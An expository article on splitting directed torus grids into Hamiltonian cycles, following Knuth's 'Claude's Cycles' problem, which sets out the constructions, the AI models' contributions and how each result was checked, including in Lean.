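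The proof generalizes the earlier product argument. For each i from 1 to r, the arcs that follow the i-th cycle in any of the digraphs together form a copy of D_d(n), and each of these r copies splits into d Hamiltonian cycles.

This gives decompositions of some grids with several different sides. The 2 × 12 and 4 × 6 grids both have 24 vertices, and by Keating's criterion each splits into two Hamiltonian cycles. Their product, the 2 × 12 × 4 × 6 grid with 576 vertices, therefore splits into four Hamiltonian cycles. The method needs digraphs of equal size. The theorem would be false without that condition, and the 3 × 4 grid is a counterexample.

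### Other steps on the same vertices

We can also change the steps of D_d(m) and keep its vertices. A list of d steps is a basis if every vertex can be written mod m as a sum of multiples of them in exactly one way, or equivalently if the determinant of the list is a unit mod m. If the new steps form a basis, a change of coordinates takes the original steps to the new ones, so it also turns a decomposition of D_d(m) into a decomposition of the new digraph.

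For example, suppose the three steps on triples are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), so that each raises two coordinates. Their determinant is 2, so they form a basis exactly when m is odd. The digraph therefore splits into three Hamiltonian cycles for every odd m ≥ 3. For even m, every step keeps the parity of the coordinate sum, so a path from 000 can reach only half of the vertices and no Hamiltonian cycle exists.

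If a longer list of steps splits into k bases, Park obtains kd Hamiltonian cycles, d from the arcs of each basis. For odd m, the three steps above and the three ordinary ones together give six cycles. Allowing each coordinate of D_d(m) to go down as well as up gives 2d cycles.

If m is a power of a prime p, then kd steps split into k bases exactly when, after the steps are reduced mod p, every subspace of dimension r contains at most kr of them. For example, four steps on pairs mod 4 split into two bases exactly when no step has two even coordinates and no more than two steps have the same pattern of odd and even coordinates. Park derives this test from a theorem of Edmonds on splitting a set of vectors into independent sets. If the steps fail the test, the basis method does not apply, but the digraph might still have a decomposition of another kind.

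If several primes divide m, a single split into bases has to work for all of them. Park shows how this can fail with four steps on pairs mod 30:

(1, 0), (15, 16), (10, 21) and (6, 25).

There are three ways to divide them into two pairs. For each division, the table shows the two determinants and the prime factor of 30 that rules it out.

| Pairs of steps | Determinants | Fails mod |
|---|---|---|
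| First and second; third and fourth | 16 and 124 | 2 |
| First and third; second and fourth | 21 and 279 | 3 |
| First and fourth; second and third | 25 and 155 | 5 |

For each of the primes 2, 3 and 5, two of the three divisions give bases, but every division fails for one of these primes, so none works mod 30. Together, the four steps still reach every vertex, since four times the second minus three times the third is (0, 1) mod 30. This rules out the most obvious obstacle to a decomposition, but the basis method can't provide a decomposition.

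### Adding layers

Park's other extension keeps the return maps and adds layers. In D_d(m), a vertex's layer and d − 1 of its coordinates determine the remaining coordinate, so we can describe each step as going up one layer and raising at most one of those d − 1 coordinates by 1.

We can insert m more layers on which each colour repeats a single step, with a different step for each colour. After m equal steps, every coordinate is back at its old value mod m, so the return maps do not change. Repeating this gives a decomposition with am layers for every whole number a ≥ 1.

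The resulting digraph differs from the grid with sides am, m, …, m. For m = 3, d = 3 and a = 2, it has 54 vertices in six layers of nine, and the 3 × 3 × 6 grid also has 54 vertices. But every arc in the layered digraph goes up one layer, so its shortest directed cycle has length 6, while the grid has cycles of length 3. Both digraphs have decompositions, but for different reasons.

### Which other steps work?

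Park asks which other sets of steps allow a construction that still works after repeated coordinate splitting, and which explicit families go beyond bases and added layers. In 1997, Meng and Huang gave conditions that are necessary and sufficient for two steps on a finite abelian group. For more than two steps, they proved only that their conditions are sufficient.

Unequal grids are part of the same question. Coordinate splitting replaces one side with two sides of that length, so it cannot create a new length. The starting assignment must therefore already include every different length, and these can cause the same arithmetic problems as in the two-sided grids.

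The four steps mod 30 would be a good test case. Their digraph has 900 vertices and 3,600 arcs, far fewer than the largest one Stappers decomposed by computer, so a search might well find four Hamiltonian cycles. That would settle this example, but a general answer would still need a way to build decompositions when no division into bases exists.

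## Who and what produced the extensions, and how they were checked

AI systems contributed to nearly all the work that followed Claude's rule, but the records of what they did vary widely in detail. For example, Ho Boon Suan's entire conversation with GPT-5.4 Pro is online, while Park's September paper names five models and refers readers elsewhere for how the work was divided.

### Questions, models and checks

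| Person and question | Model | What the model contributed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stappers: Knuth's problem, in Knuth's wording | Claude Opus 4.6 | The rule for odd m, and solutions for single even m | For the odd rule: Stappers's tests, Knuth's proof, Kim Morrison's Lean verification |
| Ho: even m | GPT-5.3-codex | The program for even m ≥ 8 | Ho's tests, then a written proof |
| Ho: does the program always work? | GPT-5.4 Pro | The 14-page proof | Knuth called it apparently flawless |
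| Reitbauer: another rule for odd m | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Help with the proof | Knuth's list of 760 valid rules includes the rule |
| Aquino-Michaels: odd and even m | GPT and Claude | Work towards one rule for odd m and one for even m | Knuth accepted both rules |
| Park: dimension 5, odd m | GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 Codex, Claude Opus 4.7 | Proof ideas, draft Lean code and wording, respectively | Park and Lean |
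| Park: every dimension, odd m | GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 Codex | Not itemised in the September paper | Park, and Lean for an earlier proof |
| Park: every dimension, even m | GPT-6-Pro, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT 6 Astra | Not itemised in the September paper | Park, Lean, and a Python script for particular m |

A person chose the question in every row. Knuth had posed the three-dimensional problem for all m, so Stappers, Ho and Aquino-Michaels were working on his question. Park extended it to higher dimensions. People also had to keep some of the sessions going. Stappers restarted Claude when it stopped on random errors, and reminded it after every two or three test programs to write down its progress.

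### What the records show

GPT-5.4 Pro's proof is the best documented of these contributions. Knuth prints the prompt, and Ho told him that the paper was entirely the machine's doing and needed no editing. The prompt contains no idea for the proof, but it links to Knuth's note, so the model had access to a proof for odd m that follows the paths from layer to layer.

Ho reported that GPT-5.3-codex generated the program that GPT-5.4 Pro analysed, but Knuth's note does not include the prompts, so it is unclear how far Ho steered the search. Reitbauer described reaching his proof by pasting text between two models, but he did not say which model supplied which step, or whether either model helped to find the rule.

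Park's own summary of the contributions to the five-dimensional paper lists them by task. GPT-5.5 Pro helped design the table for choosing directions from the pattern of zeros and work through the cases in the return-map proof. GPT-5.5 Codex helped draft the Lean code, and Claude Opus 4.7 helped with the writing.

The disclosure in the September paper is more general. Park writes that generative AI "contributed extensively" to the proofs, finite calculations, Lean code and exposition. AI systems also compared research notes and helped develop some of the return and selection arguments. Park chose the research direction and proof strategy, reviewed the mathematics, and takes sole responsibility for the results. The paper refers readers to its earlier version and to a contribution record in the Lean release for the division of work.

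This disclosure shows that AI did a substantial part of the mathematics, but not which model had which idea. For instance, it does not state whether GPT-6-Pro, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT 6 Astra or Park first thought of carrying a three-colour exchange through the splits.

### Aquino-Michaels's two agents

Aquino-Michaels used GPT and Claude as two agents that shared their data. Knuth described their skills as complementary. The work led to a new rule for odd m and the comparatively simple rule for even m. Aquino-Michaels also found the paper by Darijani, Miraftab and Witte Morris on Hamiltonian paths without a common arc, which Knuth had missed.

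The subtitle of *Completing Claude's Cycles* is "Multi-agent structured exploration on an open combinatorial problem", and the paper analyses the collaboration as well as the mathematics. Knuth calls this analysis careful and thinks it could matter for how people tackle new problems. His note does not summarise the analysis's findings.

One success cannot show that two agents do better than one without a comparison in which each model also works alone, with similar time and guidance. The other attempts on even m allow only a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 got stuck on a general construction when Stappers used it without another language model, but Ho obtained both a program and its proof using only OpenAI models. Combining GPT and Claude was therefore not necessary to settle even m, although it may have helped Aquino-Michaels find a simpler rule.

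In March 2026 Aquino-Michaels also made progress on a problem about self-stabilising computer systems that dates back to a 1974 paper by Edsger Dijkstra. Knuth and his students had tried and failed to solve it in a 1985 seminar. According to Knuth, Aquino-Michaels found exact solutions for up to six processors and improved the known bounds for up to ten. Aquino-Michaels again used language models as research agents, this time with constraint solvers and Lean's mathematical library.

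### Which results build on Claude's rule

Knuth's proof, his count of the 760 similar rules and Morrison's verification all start from Claude's rule. Stappers's second session with Claude also built on it.

Reitbauer's rule has the same form as Claude's, and Knuth presents it as a replacement for three lines of his version of Claude's program. It still needs its own proof, because its return maps are different.

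Ho's program uses a different pattern from Claude's rule, and its proof does not assume that Claude's rule works. But Ho, Reitbauer and Aquino-Michaels all had results by 6 March, within about a week of the date on Knuth's note, so Claude's success most likely prompted at least some of this work, even where the constructions are new.

In the five-dimensional paper, Park describes the constructions by Knuth and Aquino-Michaels as independent of the March paper. "Independent" here should mean discovered separately, since Park's rule for odd m turned out to be equivalent to one of Knuth's 760, and all these constructions use the layers.

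The September theorem for all dimensions does not depend on Claude's rule, so an error in the proof of that rule would not affect it. If m is odd or d is even, the proof starts from a ring on which every colour uses the same direction. The remaining case, even m and odd d, needs other constructions, which do not use Claude's rule either.

### Does the formal statement match the problem?

A Lean proof consists of a formal statement and an argument for it. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, checks every step of the argument in the same way whether a person or GPT-5.5 Codex wrote the code. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of an easier one.

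For three dimensions, the Formal Conjectures entry on Knuth's problem gives a useful statement for comparison, despite its outdated label for even m. The entry uses the digraph D_3(m) and defines a Hamiltonian cycle as a permutation σ of the vertices such that

- an arc leads from each vertex v to σ(v);
- σ is a single cycle;
- σ moves every vertex.

A decomposition consists of three such permutations, with every arc in exactly one of them.

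Small changes to these definitions would make the theorem much easier. If each arc did not have to belong to exactly one cycle, three overlapping cycles would be enough, such as the rotated Gray-code cycles that Claude tried. If the permutations did not have to be single cycles, the obvious rule would be a solution. If a cycle could follow arcs backwards, the statement would reduce to the classical theorem on undirected grids.

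The definition requires σ to move every vertex because mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, still counts a permutation as a cycle if it leaves some elements fixed. On 27 vertices, a loop through three of them would count as a cycle even if the other 24 stayed fixed. For m ≥ 2 the requirement is redundant, because every arc changes a coordinate, but it makes the definition easier to check. The entry also explicitly excludes m = 0, because mathlib treats the integers mod 0 as the ordinary integers.

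Park's formal statement represents a vertex as a function that gives each of the d coordinates a value mod m. It assigns every arc a colour and requires that, for each colour, the map from each vertex to its successor be a single cycle. For d = 3 and m ≥ 3, this is equivalent to the Formal Conjectures definition. The colours give three permutations, each arc belongs to one of them, and none of them fixes a vertex. Park's five-dimensional formalisation also keeps the arcs directed, as in the written theorem.

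### What is trusted beyond the kernel?

Every Lean proof rests on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists those that a theorem uses. Three are standard in mathlib:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick an element from any non-empty collection.
- `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal when a construction groups them together.

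Mathematicians routinely use these principles, and relying on them is no special weakness of a proof about grids.

Lean can also settle a finite question with `native_decide`, which compiles and runs a program that tests the claim. If the program returns "true", Lean adds an axiom recording the result. This method is much faster for large tables, but the kernel does not repeat the calculation, so a reader has to trust the compiler and the machinery that runs the compiled program as well as the kernel. An error in that machinery could in principle let a false result through.

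### Morrison's verification of the odd case

Morrison, a member of the Lean community, had posted a formal version of Knuth's proof by 4 March 2026. Kevin Buzzard told Knuth, who was glad of the check because he had "been getting more errorprone lately".

The verification covers Claude's rule for every odd m. It does not cover even m, Knuth's count of 760 rules, or his claim that 996 cycles extend to every odd m. Knuth does not report which axioms the proof uses. Running `#print axioms` on its main theorem would show whether it relies on any beyond the standard three.

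A formal proof also does not guarantee that the published text is correct. Knuth's revision of 6 March still had the misprint in the condition for the middle layers, two days after Morrison's verification went online. Lean had checked the formal definitions and argument but could not compare them with the wording of the note.

### Park's September release

The Lean release for the all-dimensions theorem is dated 11 September 2026, six days before the paper. Park lists the exact versions of the code, Lean and mathlib so others can repeat the check. The final theorem is called `TorusAll.all_moduli_tori_all_dimensions`. The table gives the number of axioms from `native_decide` that each main result uses in addition to the three standard axioms.

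| Formal result | Axioms from compiled computations |
|---|---|
| D_d(m) for even d ≥ 2 and even m ≥ 4 | 0 |
| D_5(m) for even m ≥ 6 | 0 |
| D_d(m) for odd d ≥ 7 and even m ≥ 4 | 0 |
| D_d(m) for every d ≥ 2 and even m ≥ 4 | 18 |
| D_d(m) for every d ≥ 2 and every m ≥ 3 | 106 |

Each count covers everything the proof of that theorem uses across all d and m. Someone who needs only D_7(4) can rely on the result for odd d ≥ 7 without trusting any of the 106 computations.

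Of the 106 computations, 88 come from an earlier proof for odd m, and the other 18 are in the even part. Fourteen of those 18 check first returns of Route E at m = 6 and m = 8 in three dimensions, and four check a decomposition of D_5(4).

The total of 106 computations depends more on which proofs Park combined than on how much computation the theorem needs. The symmetric construction for even m also gives three-dimensional decompositions, and its formal proof uses only the standard axioms, so using it in place of Route E should remove the 14 checks. The short splitting proof for odd m has no finite cases, so a complete formalisation of it would make another 88 computations unnecessary. With both changes, only the four for D_5(4) would remain.

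These cases also have good support outside Lean. The short written proof covers every odd m without the 88 computations, and the returns of Route E at m = 6 are few enough to check by hand. For D_5(4), the paper describes a different decomposition from the one in the Lean release, and a Python script checks it. An error in Lean's compiler would not affect that check.

The script also tests the paper's formulas for other values of m. By default it covers the three-dimensional return tables for even m from 4 to 120 and the five-dimensional construction for even m from 4 to 14.

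### Written arguments outside the release

The release does not follow the September paper line by line. Park lists several written arguments that it does not cover:

- the method of choosing colours in the short proof for odd m, with totals of ±1 and ±2;
- the most general version of the theorem on keeping marks in order during a split, where the new coordinate can undergo arbitrary permutations (the release covers the case in which steps add to it, which is the one that coordinate splitting needs);
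- the exact classification of the groups of cycles that allow a suitable choice;
- several supplementary results on boundary cases, allocation and transfer.

The paper's list of principal Lean theorems also omits the corollaries on products of digraphs and other sets of steps. These follow from the main theorem by fairly short arguments, but Lean may not have checked them.

Even so, the release contains a complete formal proof of the main theorem, which states that a decomposition exists for every d ≥ 2 and m ≥ 3. In some cases the formal proof uses a different argument from the paper's, so it does not verify every construction in the paper. For example, an error in the short odd proof would require a correction to the paper but would not affect the formal theorem.

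### Knuth's Christmas lecture

Knuth returned to the problem on 3 December 2026 in his annual Christmas lecture at Stanford, "Claude and The Art of Computer Programming". According to the advance description in Stanford's *Donald Knuth’s Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), he would discuss the current state of AI tools, which were "unthinkable five years ago and unreliable a year ago", based on his experience of writing and revising his books.

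The recording went private after the livestream, and Stanford plans to post it later. Until then, Faisal's news report is probably the best source for what Knuth said. Faisal writes that the lecture took stock of what language models had done to Knuth's life's work. The report also recounts the work on the grid problem, from Knuth's solution for m = 3 to Claude's program and the proof for odd m.

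Faisal also mentions Morrison's verification and the solution of the even case by other researchers, but does not attribute these remarks to Knuth, so it is unclear how much Knuth said about even m. The report does not mention higher dimensions.

Much of the rest concerned error reports. Knuth has long paid $2.56 for each mistake a reader finds in his books. He told the audience that AI users began sending far more reports around May, with more than 200 errors in some emails and as many as 300 reports on some days. He spent November trying to keep up but couldn't, and has suspended the payments. Knuth's website confirms a temporary moratorium on reports for the same reason.

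Readers now also send Knuth unsolicited AI-generated answers to the research questions in his books. The grid problem began as one of those questions. According to Faisal, Knuth has added a "BREAKING NEWS" section to his website for such answers, including some to problems he had only begun to pose.
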